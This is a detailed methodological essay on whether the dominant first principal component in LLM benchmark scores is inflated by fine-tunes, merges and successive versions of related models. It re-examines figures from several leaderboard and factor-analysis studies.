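The rule for the 591 models compares names, which are a poor guide to where a model came from. For example, Matter-0.2-7B-DPO, by 0-hero, has Mistral's architecture and 7.242 billion parameters in Hugging Face's version 2 table. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, by teknium, is a fine-tune of Mistral-7B with almost the same number of parameters. The rule would keep both because their full names are more than 20 edits apart.

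The rule can also make the opposite error. Meta trained the first Llama and Llama 2 separately, but the 7B versions of both have exactly the same number of parameters. On Hugging Face they have names such as huggyllama/llama-7b and meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf, which are 11 edits apart. The rule would treat these two base models as one and discard an independent case that the sample needs.

Twenty edits is a wide margin. The distance between two names can't exceed the length of the longer one, since replacing every character is enough. Two models of equal size whose names have 20 characters or fewer will therefore always count as too similar, so whether a model is kept depends partly on the length of its name.

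The median size of the surviving models is 7.24 billion parameters, the same as Mistral-7B, which hints that many of them may be derived from it. Llama-2-7B, the other very popular base model of the time, has 6.74 billion. A single model with 7.24 billion parameters could produce this median if it fell in the middle, but that exact value would be unlikely unless many models shared it.

Half of the 2,415 models had been on the leaderboard for less than 147 days. If Ilić and Gignac counted back from their download, these models were added after mid-October 2023, about two weeks after Mistral-7B came out. The dates also suggest that a large part of the sample could be descendants of this base model, and the rule would keep most of those with unrelated names.

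Ilić and Gignac reply that descent doesn't determine how distinct a model is. They rank models by uniqueness. Entirely new architectures trained from scratch come first. Large pretrained models, models with unusual fine-tuning, and merges with substantial further training share second place. Simple fine-tunes and merges come below them, and clones come last. Ilić and Gignac also list many details of training that can affect performance, including its duration, the batch size, the training objective, how the text is split into tokens, and the optimisation algorithm. They believe that discarding 85% of the entries left them with more or less the relatively unique models that existed in the first half of 2024.

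Some items on this list weaken their argument. The original training objective and the tokenization normally come with the base model, so anyone who fine-tunes Mistral-7B inherits both. These details separate Mistral from Llama but not one Mistral fine-tune from another. Fine-tunes do differ in the duration, data and batch size of their further training, and these can certainly change scores. But in Jin and colleagues' figures, light fine-tuning shifted a model's scores by only about a fifth of the distance between two base models on benchmarks other than IFEval, which was not part of version 1.

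The disagreement is about what counts as a case. A study of the models that people could choose from in 2024 can reasonably count each distinctive fine-tune, and the sample of 591 is a sensible attempt to collect them. A study of whether abilities go together whenever a developer trains a language model from scratch needs separate base models, and the 591 may come from only a few dozen of these. Ilić and Gignac's interval for the correlation with size, 0.48 to 0.59, comes from resampling the models. If they drew the models one by one, the interval is probably too narrow for the second kind of study.

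### Two clusters of scores

The published table contains another clue about the sample that doesn't depend on names. It lists the excess kurtosis of the scores on each test, which measures the shape of their distribution. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the scores' distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations, minus three. It is 0 for a normal distribution, −1.2 for a completely flat one, and −2, the lowest possible value, for two spikes of equal height with nothing between them.

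The five tests of history and general knowledge have values between −1.47 and −1.64. No symmetrical distribution with a single peak can have a value below −1.2, and the score distributions for these five tests are only slightly lopsided. So the scores must be bunched towards two ends, with relatively few models in the middle.

One bunch is probably near 25%, the score expected from guessing, because all five tests offer four options. Suppose that 40% of the models average 25% and the other 60% average 65%, with a standard deviation of 6 points inside each group. This invented distribution has nearly the same shape as the real one for the test of miscellaneous knowledge, which covers topics including global facts, computer security and marketing.

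| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous knowledge, 591 models | 50.9 | 58.6 | 19.8 | −0.32 | −1.54 |
| Invented mixture of two groups | 49.0 | 59.2 | 20.5 | −0.36 | −1.53 |

A mixture of two clusters, one of models that mostly guess and one of models that can do the test, would produce the results in the table. Other mixtures would fit too, so the exact proportions aren't reliable.

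Such a split raises correlations just as the broken models did in the earlier example. In the invented mixture, the gap between the groups contributes 384 of the 420 units of variance. If the same models are in the lower group on every test, any two tests will correlate at 384 / 420, or 0.91, even if their scores are unrelated within each group.

The real correlations among the five tests average 0.96, so scores must also correlate somewhat within each group. Raising the average from 0.91 to 0.96 would require a within-group correlation of about 0.55. PC1's share of the variance would then be only about 64% within a group, compared with 97% across all the models. The 64% is rough, because it rises to 72% if the standard deviation within the groups is 7 points instead of 6, and because the two history tests have fewer than 50 questions each, so chance alone lowers their correlations. Still,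 it suggests that much of the general factor's dominance on these tests comes from the difference between models that can answer MMLU questions and models that can't.

That difference between the models is real. Nothing suggests that most of the weak ones are damaged files, and many are probably just small, since the general factor rises steeply up to 10 billion parameters. A description of the full range of open models should include them. But they add less evidence about whether abilities are correlated than their number implies, because the scores of models that guess on every test contain hardly any information about how one kind of knowledge relates to another.

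Pruning by name does not remove the two clusters and may have made the lower one relatively larger. The rule deletes a model only if another has the same number of parameters, so it would have deleted a larger share of models at the common 7B sizes than of small early models with unusual parameter counts.

Ilić and Gignac have made their data and scripts public, so other researchers could repeat the analysis on each side of the split. Splitting the models by size or training compute would be better than splitting them by score, because selecting on score would itself shrink the first component.

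## Fine-tunes of a single base model

Pruning by name may barely change the mix of families on the leaderboard. Analysing the fine-tunes of one base model on their own shows the effect of descent more directly, because differences between bases can't affect the result. Jin and colleagues did this for the eight most used bases in version 2. If the first component's large share of the variance came only from gaps between base models, that share should be much smaller within a family. On average it was no smaller, although the first component within a family may measure something different from the one across families.

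### Raw or standardised scores

Jin and colleagues began with all 4,576 entries. The first three principal components accounted for 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance in the six benchmark scores, or 97% in total.

The paper does not state whether the scores were standardised, but they probably weren't. An appendix says that the three dimensions fit GPQA and MuSR poorly, partly because models score low on both and the principal components therefore tend to give them little weight. But components give little weight to benchmarks whose scores have a narrow spread, whatever their average, and standardising would have prevented this. Wang's analysis of the same number of entries also implies a PC1 share of 68% to 74% on standardised scores, slightly below the paper's 76%.

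For the whole table the choice therefore makes only a few points' difference. Inside a family it could make a great deal more.

### The first component inside each family

| Family | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 6% | 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 87% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 11% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 15% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 13% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71% | 13% | 6% |
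| Mistral-7B | 66% | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63% | 19% | 13% |
| *All 4,576 entries* | *76%* | *15%* | *6%* |

The eight PC1 shares average 76%, the same as for the whole board. Three families are above that average and five are below. So a dominant first component can appear without any differences between base models, and pooling the families doesn't consistently raise or lower its share.

With raw scores, one benchmark with a wide spread can produce a first-component share this large by itself, so the share is not enough to show that a general ability exists inside every family. Suppose that IFEval scores in a family have a standard deviation of 20 points, the other five benchmarks have standard deviations of 5 points each, and no two benchmarks correlate. The first component is then IFEval alone, and its share is 400 / (400 + 5 × 25), or 76%. With standardised scores, the share would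 be 17%.

IFEval probably dominates the first component within these families, since fine-tuning changes it far more than the other benchmarks. When Jin and colleagues later split the variation in four families into three independent sources, the one behind IFEval had a standard deviation of 16 to 24 points, compared with 4 to 7 for the other two. A first component that explains 75% of the variance within a family could therefore mean that some fine-tunes follow instructions well and others don't. The paper doesn't report the families' shares for standardised scores or the weights of their first components, so readers can't tell how much of the variance is shared among benchmarks.

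Failed fine-tunes may also cause a large share. Jin and colleagues noticed that some entries scored lower on average than their base model. Removing these entries greatly reduced the variance on BBH and MMLU-Pro, so much of the variation among fine-tunes of the same base on those two benchmarks comes from models that fine-tuning damaged. Such models can raise the correlations between tests, as the broken models did in the earlier example. Repeating the eight analyses without them would show how much they affect the share.

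### Similar subspaces with different first components

Jin and colleagues were less interested in the shares than in whether different families vary in the same directions. Each entry is a point in a six-dimensional space, with one dimension per benchmark, and a family's first three components span a three-dimensional subspace of it. The researchers measured the distance between these subspaces for every pair of families.

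They call the measure a cosine distance but give no formula. A common way to compute one has three steps:

1. Find the two directions, one in each subspace, with the smallest angle between them.
2. Find the next closest pair among directions at right angles to the first pair, and then a third pair in the same way.
3. Average the cosines of the three angles, or their squares, and subtract the result from one.

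The distance is 0 for identical subspaces and 1 for subspaces at right angles in every direction.

The Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B families had nearly the same subspace, with pairwise distances of at most 0.03. Gemma-2-9B was 0.23 to 0.27 from these five, Mistral-7B was 0.31 to 0.36, and Qwen2.5-0.5B was 0.28 to 0.33. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were only 0.05 apart.

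The five matching families have PC1 shares from 63% to 87%, so knowing that families share a subspace is little help in predicting their PC1 shares. Families that share a subspace can also have different first components. For example, if the fine-tunes of two bases differ only on IFEval and MATH, both families lie in the same plane. But if one family varies mostly on IFEval and the other mostly on MATH, their first components will be almost at right angles.

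The distances can also exaggerate how different two families are, because all three directions count equally however little variance they carry. Two subspaces that share two directions and have the third at right angles are 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, apart, and several of the published distances are close to this. In Gemma-2-9B the third component accounts for only 2% of the variance. In Qwen2.5-0.5B the third accounts for 6% and the fourth for 5%, so a slightly different set of models could easily reverse their order. The families that lie apart may therefore differ mainly in a minor direction. But a distance of 0.33 could also come from moderate differences in all three directions, and only the separate angles would show which is the case.

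In a larger comparison of 20 base models, ten others had subspaces within 0.06 of Llama-3-8B's. Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and two sizes of Gemma 2 formed a second group, within 0.08 of one another. The groups do not correspond to developers, and they depend on the benchmarks. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B had nearly the same subspace on version 1 of the leaderboard but are 0.32 apart on version 2. This may be because a benchmark contributes almost nothing to components computed from raw scores if a family's members hardly differ on it, such as a mathematics test they all fail.

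Jin and colleagues argue that a single PCA of the whole leaderboard can hide differences like these. One of their illustrations is weaker than it looks, because the whole board's three-dimensional subspace fits the relatives of Qwen2.5-14B better than it fits the average entry. They measured each entry's distance from that subspace as a fraction of the length of its score vector. The distribution for the Qwen2.5-14B relatives does differ from that for all entries, but its average is lower, at 5.2% compared with 8.7%.

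Their comparison of groups by size and training data is more convincing. Large models trained on little text, small models trained on little text, and large models trained on a lot of text had subspaces only 0.02 apart. But many of the most common bases within these groups were 0.2 to 0.35 apart. A pooled sample can therefore look uniform even when the model families in it differ.

### Fine-tuning and scale push scores in different directions

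Whether extra fine-tunes raise or lower the share depends on whether they spread along the same direction as the bases. The table below gives figures from Jin and colleagues. One row shows the gap between the weakest and strongest of the four base models they tested, and the other shows their estimate of the average effect of fine-tuning, adjusted for pretraining compute. The two rows may use slightly different scales for some benchmarks, so the signs are more reliable than the exact sizes.

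| Difference, in points | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B minus Llama-3-8B, both bases | +24 | +15 | +24 | +7 | +8 | +20 |
| Estimated average effect of fine-tuning | +13.9 | −0.9 | +3.7 | −2.2 | +1.6 | −4.4 |

A better base model scores higher on every benchmark, whereas fine-tuning raises scores on three benchmarks and lowers them on the other three. Adding chat versions to a list of base models therefore tends to weaken the correlation between IFEval and MMLU-Pro. This would lower the PC1 share if the scores are standardised. With raw scores, it could raise the share instead, because fine-tuning widens the spread of IFEval scores and PC1 can capture that extra variance.

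The estimate is an average, and it assumes that users fine-tuned different bases for the same mix of purposes, an assumption that Jin and colleagues themselves find hard to defend. If users picked Qwen models for mathematics because those models respond well to mathematical training, the estimate mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the choice of base. Its negative signs are at least plausible, since the chat versions of Qwen2.5-14B scored 8 points below their base on GPQA and 4 points below it on MMLU-Pro.

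Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found a similar contrast at the level of individual questions. They compared all ten pairs of five Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tunes, measuring how closely each pair agreed on which questions they got right. The correlation was 0.94 on MMLU's exam questions but only 0.40 on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, so fine-tuning had changed which arithmetic problems the models solved much more than which exam questions they could answer.

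How similar sibling models look depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. If all the questions are pooled, MMLU dominates with 14,042 questions to GSM8K's 1,319, and the correlation is 0.90. The leaderboard weights benchmarks equally, so Yang and Chen also calculated how strongly siblings' average scores would correlate across new draws of questions. The result was 0.46, because GSM8K, the smaller test, contributes most of the chance variation. It rose to 0.92 when they drew whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions. These correlations are across questions rather than models, so they can't be converted into a PC1 share, but they are a reason not to use a single number for how alike siblings are.

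Some researchers avoid the problem by defining families more narrowly. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) counts Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as two families, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict from one family to another. Under that definition, the increase in IFEval score from base to chat model would count as a difference between families, and the variance within families would be much smaller.

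### Predicting missing scores from relatives

As described earlier, the relatives of Qwen2.5-14B predict one another's missing scores better than the whole leaderboard does. Jin and colleagues show the source of this advantage in an appendix. They left three benchmarks complete and hid half of the models' scores on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible choices of three benchmarks. The averages below are grouped by whether IFEval and MATH were among the complete benchmarks.

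| Complete benchmarks include | Choices | Error using the whole board | Error using the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both IFEval and MATH | 4 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| IFEval but not MATH | 6 | 12.1 | 6.9 |
| MATH but not IFEval | 6 | 16.6 | 12.0 |
| Neither | 4 | 20.3 | 14.2 |

(Errors are root mean square errors in percentage points.)

Using the family's scores instead of the whole leaderboard's improves predictions only for IFEval and MATH, the two benchmarks that fine-tuning raises most. When both are known and the hidden scores come from BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, the whole leaderboard does equally well, and in one of those four cases slightly better, although Jin and colleagues write that the family was never worse. The relations among these four general benchmarks therefore seem to carry over from the rest of the leaderboard to this family, which is mildly encouraging for the search for a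 general factor there.

The advantage could come from a difference in the family's average scores, even if its members vary in the same way as other models. If relatives of Qwen2.5-14B usually do better at mathematics than other entries with the same BBH score, a method that uses only relatives will account for this, while one that uses the whole board will predict mathematics scores that are too low. The test shows that knowing the base model helps predict scores, but it can't distinguish a different average from a different direction of variation.

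The basic result has independent support. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, predicted which questions a model would answer correctly, using 2,934 models and about 21,000 questions from version 2. Their method represents each model by a short list of numbers and adds a penalty of

½ × sum of *A*ᵤᵥ × (squared distance between the lists for *u* and *v*)

where *A*ᵤᵥ is 1 if one of the two models descends directly from the other and 0 if not. The penalty pulls parents and children together, so a new model with few known results borrows from its relatives. It raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points on some tasks. The method that Tamura and colleagues used for comparison already knew each model's architecture, its size, and whether it was a fine-tune or a merge. Descent therefore adds information that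 these details don't capture.

### A causal chain of abilities

The main aim of Jin and colleagues was to find out which abilities affect which others. In their model, the base influences every ability, so it is a common cause that an analyst has to hold constant. Fine-tuning is an intervention, an outside push on one or more abilities. They assume three abilities in a fixed order:

first = ε₁

second = *a* × first + ε₂

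third = *b* × first + *c* × second + ε₃

The ε terms are the pushes. Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the three abilities. The weights are the same for every base model, but *a*, *b*, *c* and the sizes of the pushes can differ between bases.

Correlations alone can't reveal the order, so the method relies on the shape of the distributions and on comparing families:

1. In each family, independent component analysis looks for three weighted sums of the benchmark scores that are as statistically independent as possible. These are the estimated pushes.
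2. For each possible way of ordering the pushes, the method finds the set of three abilities, common to all families, that best reproduces them.
3. It keeps the ordering that leaves the least dependence among the pushes.

The best result came from four families: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Including Qwen2-7B made the fit worse, although its subspace was nearly the same. The first ability draws mainly on BBH and MMLU-Pro, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as general problem solving. The second follows IFEval, so they call it instruction following, and the third is almost identical to the MATH score. The effect of the second ability on the third, *c*, is about 0.3 for the two Llama families and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the two Qwen families.

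The causal interpretation depends most on the pushes being independent. Users choose their training data, and a popular chat dataset may well contain both instructions and mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on it would raise both abilities, and the fitted model could wrongly include an effect of one on the other. The pushes must also be non-normal, because independent normal variables with the same variance stay independent when rotated, so the data wouldn't determine a unique set of directions. Finally, the families must differ enough in *a*, *b* and *c* for the comparison to identify the three abilities.

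The model has no error term for individual benchmarks, so noise in a single test ends up in the ability estimates. Kearns makes the same criticism of PCA. The third ability is practically just the MATH benchmark, so luck or formatting problems on MATH would count as mathematical ability.

The published weights also make the second ability hard to interpret. It is 0.93 × IFEval + 0.77 × MATH, minus smaller amounts of the other four scores. A model that improves only at mathematics therefore also gains on this ability, which is labelled "instruction following". If the other four scores stay the same, the second ability remains unchanged only if IFEval falls by about 0.83 points for every point gained on MATH.

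Jin and colleagues ran interventions by training base models on IFEval's own prompts, and they cite the gains on MATH as support for the chain. Their weights allow a rough check of how large those gains should have been. For each base model, the table shows the change in the second ability multiplied by *c*.

| Base model | Rise in the second ability | *c* | Expected gain on MATH | Measured gain |
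|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35 | 0.27 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 0.59 | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21 | 0.54 | 11 | 3 |

The gains were much smaller than the model implies, and Llama-3-8B didn't gain at all. The experiment neither refutes the chain nor gives it much support, because training on a test's own prompts may raise the score without teaching the general skill, and each base had only one training run. The ordinary chat versions of the two Qwen bases gained 10 and 26 points on MATH, which would fit better, but their training may have included mathematics.

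The chain depends on the data used. Removing the entries that scored below their base model lowers the effect of the first ability on the second from 2.76 to 0.59 for Llama-3-8B and from 1.70 to −0.18 for Qwen2.5-14B. On version 1 of the leaderboard, the order is truthfulness, general reasoning, then mathematics. For three mathematics subjects within MMLU, the method puts college mathematics first, with elementary and high-school mathematics as its consequences, which Jin and colleagues call counterintuitive.

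Adding two more bases, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with 65 and 94 models respectively, changed the meaning of the first ability. Both bases have nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the original four. The second and third abilities kept their meaning, and the link between them remained. But the first changed from general problem solving to a trade-off, with positive weights on general reasoning and negative ones on more specialised skills, or the reverse. The general problem-solving and trade-off patterns both appear in the data for the individual families and fit about equally well, so the algorithm can return either. The subspace is fairly stable across these six families, but whether one of its directions should be called "general ability" depends on which families the analyst includes.

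## Samples without community fine-tunes and merges

Scores from fine-tunes of a single base model can have a dominant first component (PC1) even though no differences between base models contribute to it. The opposite kind of sample contains only base models, with no community fine-tunes, merges or copies. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) assembled 77 base models from 21 size series for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. PC1 explained nearly 80% of the variance in their scores.

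### Seventy-seven base models on eight benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict how well large models would do on difficult tasks without training any models themselves, so they needed published scores for models from many developers. They used all six benchmarks from version 1 of the leaderboard and added HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and XWinograd, which tests common sense in several languages. Most of the scores on the first six came from the leaderboard as of May 2024. The team filled in the missing ones by running the same test suite under the leaderboard's rules.

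After that, less than 1% of the scores were still missing, or at most six of the table's 616 cells. The team first filled each gap with the benchmark's average, then ran a principal component analysis, replaced the filled values with those predicted by PC1, and repeated the last two steps until the values settled. This inflates PC1's share of the variance because the filled scores lie exactly on that component, but six cells are too few to matter much.

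The first three components accounted for about 97% of the variance. The first was a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. These figures are close to the 76% and 97% that Jin and colleagues found across all entries in version 2, although the benchmarks differ.

Ruan and colleagues centred the scores but did not standardise them, so benchmarks with a narrow spread have little influence. This matters most for TruthfulQA, where the 77 models span about 30 points, compared with 55 on MMLU and more than 60 on HellaSwag. TruthfulQA scores also do not always rise with model size. In EleutherAI's Pythia series, they fall from 48 to 33 as the models grow from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, while HellaSwag scores rise from 27 to 70. Larger models may have learned more of the common falsehoods that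 the benchmark tests for. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series, both scores rise with size. Standardising would give TruthfulQA the same weight as the other benchmarks and probably lower the share of variance explained by PC1.

The smaller components contain some useful information. When Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict performance on other tasks, three components gave the most reliable results. In their equation for three-digit subtraction, the third component has a coefficient of 39.6 and PC1 has one of 6.0, though the third component varies much less between models. The team published its equations in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer base models. The predictions were reasonable and generally better than those based on training compute alone. The relations between benchmarks therefore hold to some extent for newer models, but many of the 20, such as Llama 3.1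 and Qwen2, were successors to models in the original sample.

### One recipe at several sizes

Even without community models, the rows are not independent. Models in a size series share one developer's recipe at different scales. Series also vary widely in length, with eight models each for Pythia and Meta's OPT but one each for Mistral and Mixtral. Meta made six of the 21 series and 25 of the 77 models. It made its CodeLlama models by training Llama 2 models further on code, so some of the sample's "base models" descend directly from others.

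The way scores change within a series helps explain the large first component. Ruan and colleagues estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Within each series, they found that

PC1 score ≈ *a* + *b* × log(training compute)

where *a* and *b* differ between series. Compute explained more than 90% of the variance in PC1 scores within each series that they tested. Every long series therefore adds a row of points spread along the first component. The whole sample runs from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to Llama-3-70B, which used almost 50,000 times as much compute. With a range that wide, most benchmarks will rise together.

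The differences between series are less uniform. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used almost seven times as much training compute as Qwen1.5-4B. BLOOM scores 5 points higher on HellaSwag but 26 points lower on MMLU. In a sample with more contrasts like this and fewer long series, the first component would explain a smaller share of the variance.

### Fourteen base models of about the same size

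The scores that Ruan and colleagues published also allow a sample with only one model from each size series. Fourteen of the series trained mainly on general text include a model with 6 to 7.5 billion parameters. Taking that model from each series gives a sample with no community models and almost no variation in parameter count. The following correlations, calculated from the published scores, cover the five version 1 benchmarks other than GSM8K.

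| | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| ARC | | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| HellaSwag | | | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| WinoGrande | | | | 0.43 |

The correlations average 0.74, and PC1 explains 80% of the variance in standardised scores, close to the 82% for the metabench sample of Kipnis and colleagues, which included fine-tunes. The correlation between ARC and WinoGrande is 0.96 in both samples.

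The correlation between MMLU and TruthfulQA is 0.85 in this sample, compared with 0.57 in metabench. Fine-tuning would produce a difference in this direction if it changed TruthfulQA scores independently of knowledge. But this is weak evidence, because the pair was picked out of ten and, with only 14 models, the 95% interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.58 to 0.95.

The 80% figure is also imprecise because the sample is small. With 14 models, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.91, which corresponds to PC1 shares from roughly 50% to over 90%. The result makes it unlikely that derivatives account for the whole first component, but the sample is too small to show whether they inflate its share by 10 percentage points.

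The 14 models are similar in size but not in ability. Their training data ranges from 0.18 trillion tokens for OPT to 6 trillion for Google's Gemma. Half of them score between 24% and 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and four of the others score above 61%. Separate base models therefore also split into those that can answer MMLU questions and those that cannot, a split that probably shaped Ilić and Gignac's results for 591 models.

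### Adding instruction-tuned models

Ruan and colleagues repeated their analysis on 27 models trained to follow instructions, all already evaluated on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, as well as fine-tunes that outside groups made from Meta's models, such as Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco. The first three components explained 98.6% of the variance, compared with about 97% for base models, and had similar meanings in both analyses.

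The second analysis had seven benchmarks instead of eight, so three components would cover slightly more of the variance anyway, and this small increase should not be credited to the fine-tunes. Scores for the commercial models came mostly from their developers' own documents. The three Claude models had no scores on HellaSwag or WinoGrande, and the team again filled such gaps from PC1, which favours a simple structure. The analysis still shows that a mixed set of chat models, many of them descended from Llama, can look much like a set of base models.

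### Successive versions and release dates

In samples of commercial models, the related entries are mostly successive versions from the same laboratory. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 major releases from 2019 to 2025, 21 of them from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nineteen of the 39 models had scores on all five of the paper's main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and the Diamond subset of GPQA. PC1 accounted for 90% of the variance in the standardised scores, and parallel analysis retained only PC1.

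Most of the scores came from technical reports and model cards, so many of the test settings were chosen by developers and could differ between models. Hugging Face built its leaderboard to avoid this inconsistency. Different settings would usually add noise and weaken the correlations, but a developer that always picks favourable settings could raise all of its scores together and strengthen them.

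Krakauer points out that later models are better at nearly everything because laboratories design them to improve on earlier ones. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, which explained 47% to 72% of the variance. When he repeated the analysis on the residuals, the PC1 share fell from 90% to 77%.

The earlier rule for correlations between and within families shows why. Two benchmarks that both rise in a straight line with release date have trends that correlate perfectly. Suppose that date explains 60% of the variance in each. Krakauer's remaining scores correlate at 0.71 on average, so the total correlation is

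0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.88

With five benchmarks, that gives a PC1 share of 90%, the same as in his data. If the scores were uncorrelated after removing the time trend, progress over time would still give a share of 68%. A sample that covers several years of rapid improvement will therefore have a large first component even if every laboratory improves its models at unrelated skills by separate means. However, the 77% share after removing the trend is not a corrected estimate of general ability, because removing the trend also removes real progress.

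Krakauer also divided the models into periods by release date and argues that the general component rose and then fell. The shares on four benchmarks, excluding GPQA Diamond, were as follows.

| Release dates | Models | PC1 share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

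Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories specialising, for instance in models that work through long chains of reasoning. The samples are too small to establish this. In his random tables with seven models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component explained more than 64% of the variance one time in 20. With only four models, chance would produce even larger shares, so the last figure is compatible with no correlation between the benchmarks. He describes the results for this period as only suggestive.

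He is more confident about the five-benchmark results, where the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. But 77% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.71, and seven models are too few to distinguish that reliably from the earlier period's 0.9. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80%. As scores approach the maximum, the differences between models shrink and noise makes up more of the remaining variation, which lowers the share even if laboratories haven't specialised.

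### Newer and more varied tests

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses 156 models from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates commercial and open models. It uses ten benchmarks, selected because each had scores for more than 100 models. The benchmarks cover science, programming, mathematics, long documents, instruction following and tool use, and are much more varied than a list of MMLU subjects.

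Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. All ten loadings were between 0.77 and 0.94. The 75% comes from a form of factor analysis, so it is not a PC1 share. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, the PC1 share calculated from the published loadings is about 77%.

The 156 models are distinct, but they can still be closely related. The ten that Haznitrama and colleagues chose for their new tests include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, two successive versions of Grok, and two of GLM. The developers probably reused much of their data and methods from one version to the next. As with a size series, rows can be related even if nobody outside the laboratory has made a derivative model.

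They also adapted three tests from human neuropsychology. The combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but the score on the test in which models complete patterns of pictures correlated at only 0.09. Models may have failed that test because they misread the images, and a correlation from about ten models is very uncertain. Still, a large general factor among popular benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a new kind of task will correlate with them.

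PC1 explained much less of the variance, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from 39 benchmarks into a single index. For the principal component analysis, it kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The benchmarks include video questions, computer use, games and technical drawing as well as mathematics and programming.

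Before the analysis, Epoch AI removed one kind of near-duplicate by merging results for the same model at different reasoning settings into one row, keeping the highest score on each benchmark. It then transformed the scores to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, and filled missing scores with weighted averages from the five most similar models. Filling scores this way probably strengthens the correlations, because a model that resembles strong models on the known benchmarks will get strong scores on the missing ones. The share is still low, most likely because the tests are so varied.

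The second component was only borderline in a parallel analysis. Models score higher on it if they are relatively better at tasks in which they act as agents, such as office work on a computer, than at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, from Anthropic, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. They include two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two of GPT-4o, released a few months apart. In this sample, then, part of what related models share appears as a separate component instead of adding to the first. The second component might not reach even borderline if the random tables used in the parallel analysis contained similar groups of models, or if each laboratory had equal weight.

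Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for a large first component. A single underlying ability may govern performance on very different tasks, or the abilities may be separate but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Either would produce a high PC1 share in a sample of unrelated models. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's effort on agentic programming did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

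Scores on HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, are less unified. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 of its tasks in 2023 and extracted three factors, which together explained 82% of the variation, as Ruan and colleagues report. Because that figure covers three factors, it should not be compared with the share explained by PC1 alone. Finding three factors does not rule out a large first component, since the factors could be correlated. The exact number of factors is also uncertain, because there were almost as many tasks as models.

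### Why the difference between two shares is not the inflation

| Sample | Models | Tests | Percentage reported | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, base models | 77 | 8 | PC1, unstandardised scores | Nearly 80% |
| One base model per series, 6 to 7.5 billion parameters | 14 | 5 | PC1, standardised scores | 80% |
| Krakauer, all dates | 19 | 5 | PC1, standardised scores | 90% |
| Krakauer, date trend removed | 19 | 5 | PC1, standardised residuals | 77% |
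| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One common factor | 75% |
| Epoch AI | At least eight scores each | Created since 2023 | PC1, gaps filled from similar models | About 50% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors together | 82% |

The first component also explains a high share of the variance in samples without merges or community fine-tunes. This is fairly strong evidence that the component is not only a product of the leaderboard's many copies, but it is much weaker evidence of how much those copies change the share on the leaderboard.

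Subtracting one sample's share from another's gives contradictory estimates of the effect of including related models. If metabench's 82% is taken as the figure with related models, comparing it with Krakauer's sample implies that they lower the share by 8 percentage points, while comparing it with Epoch AI's implies that they raise it by 32. The samples also differ in their tests, in how much the models' abilities vary and in how many years they cover, and each of these differences can move the share by 10 points or more.

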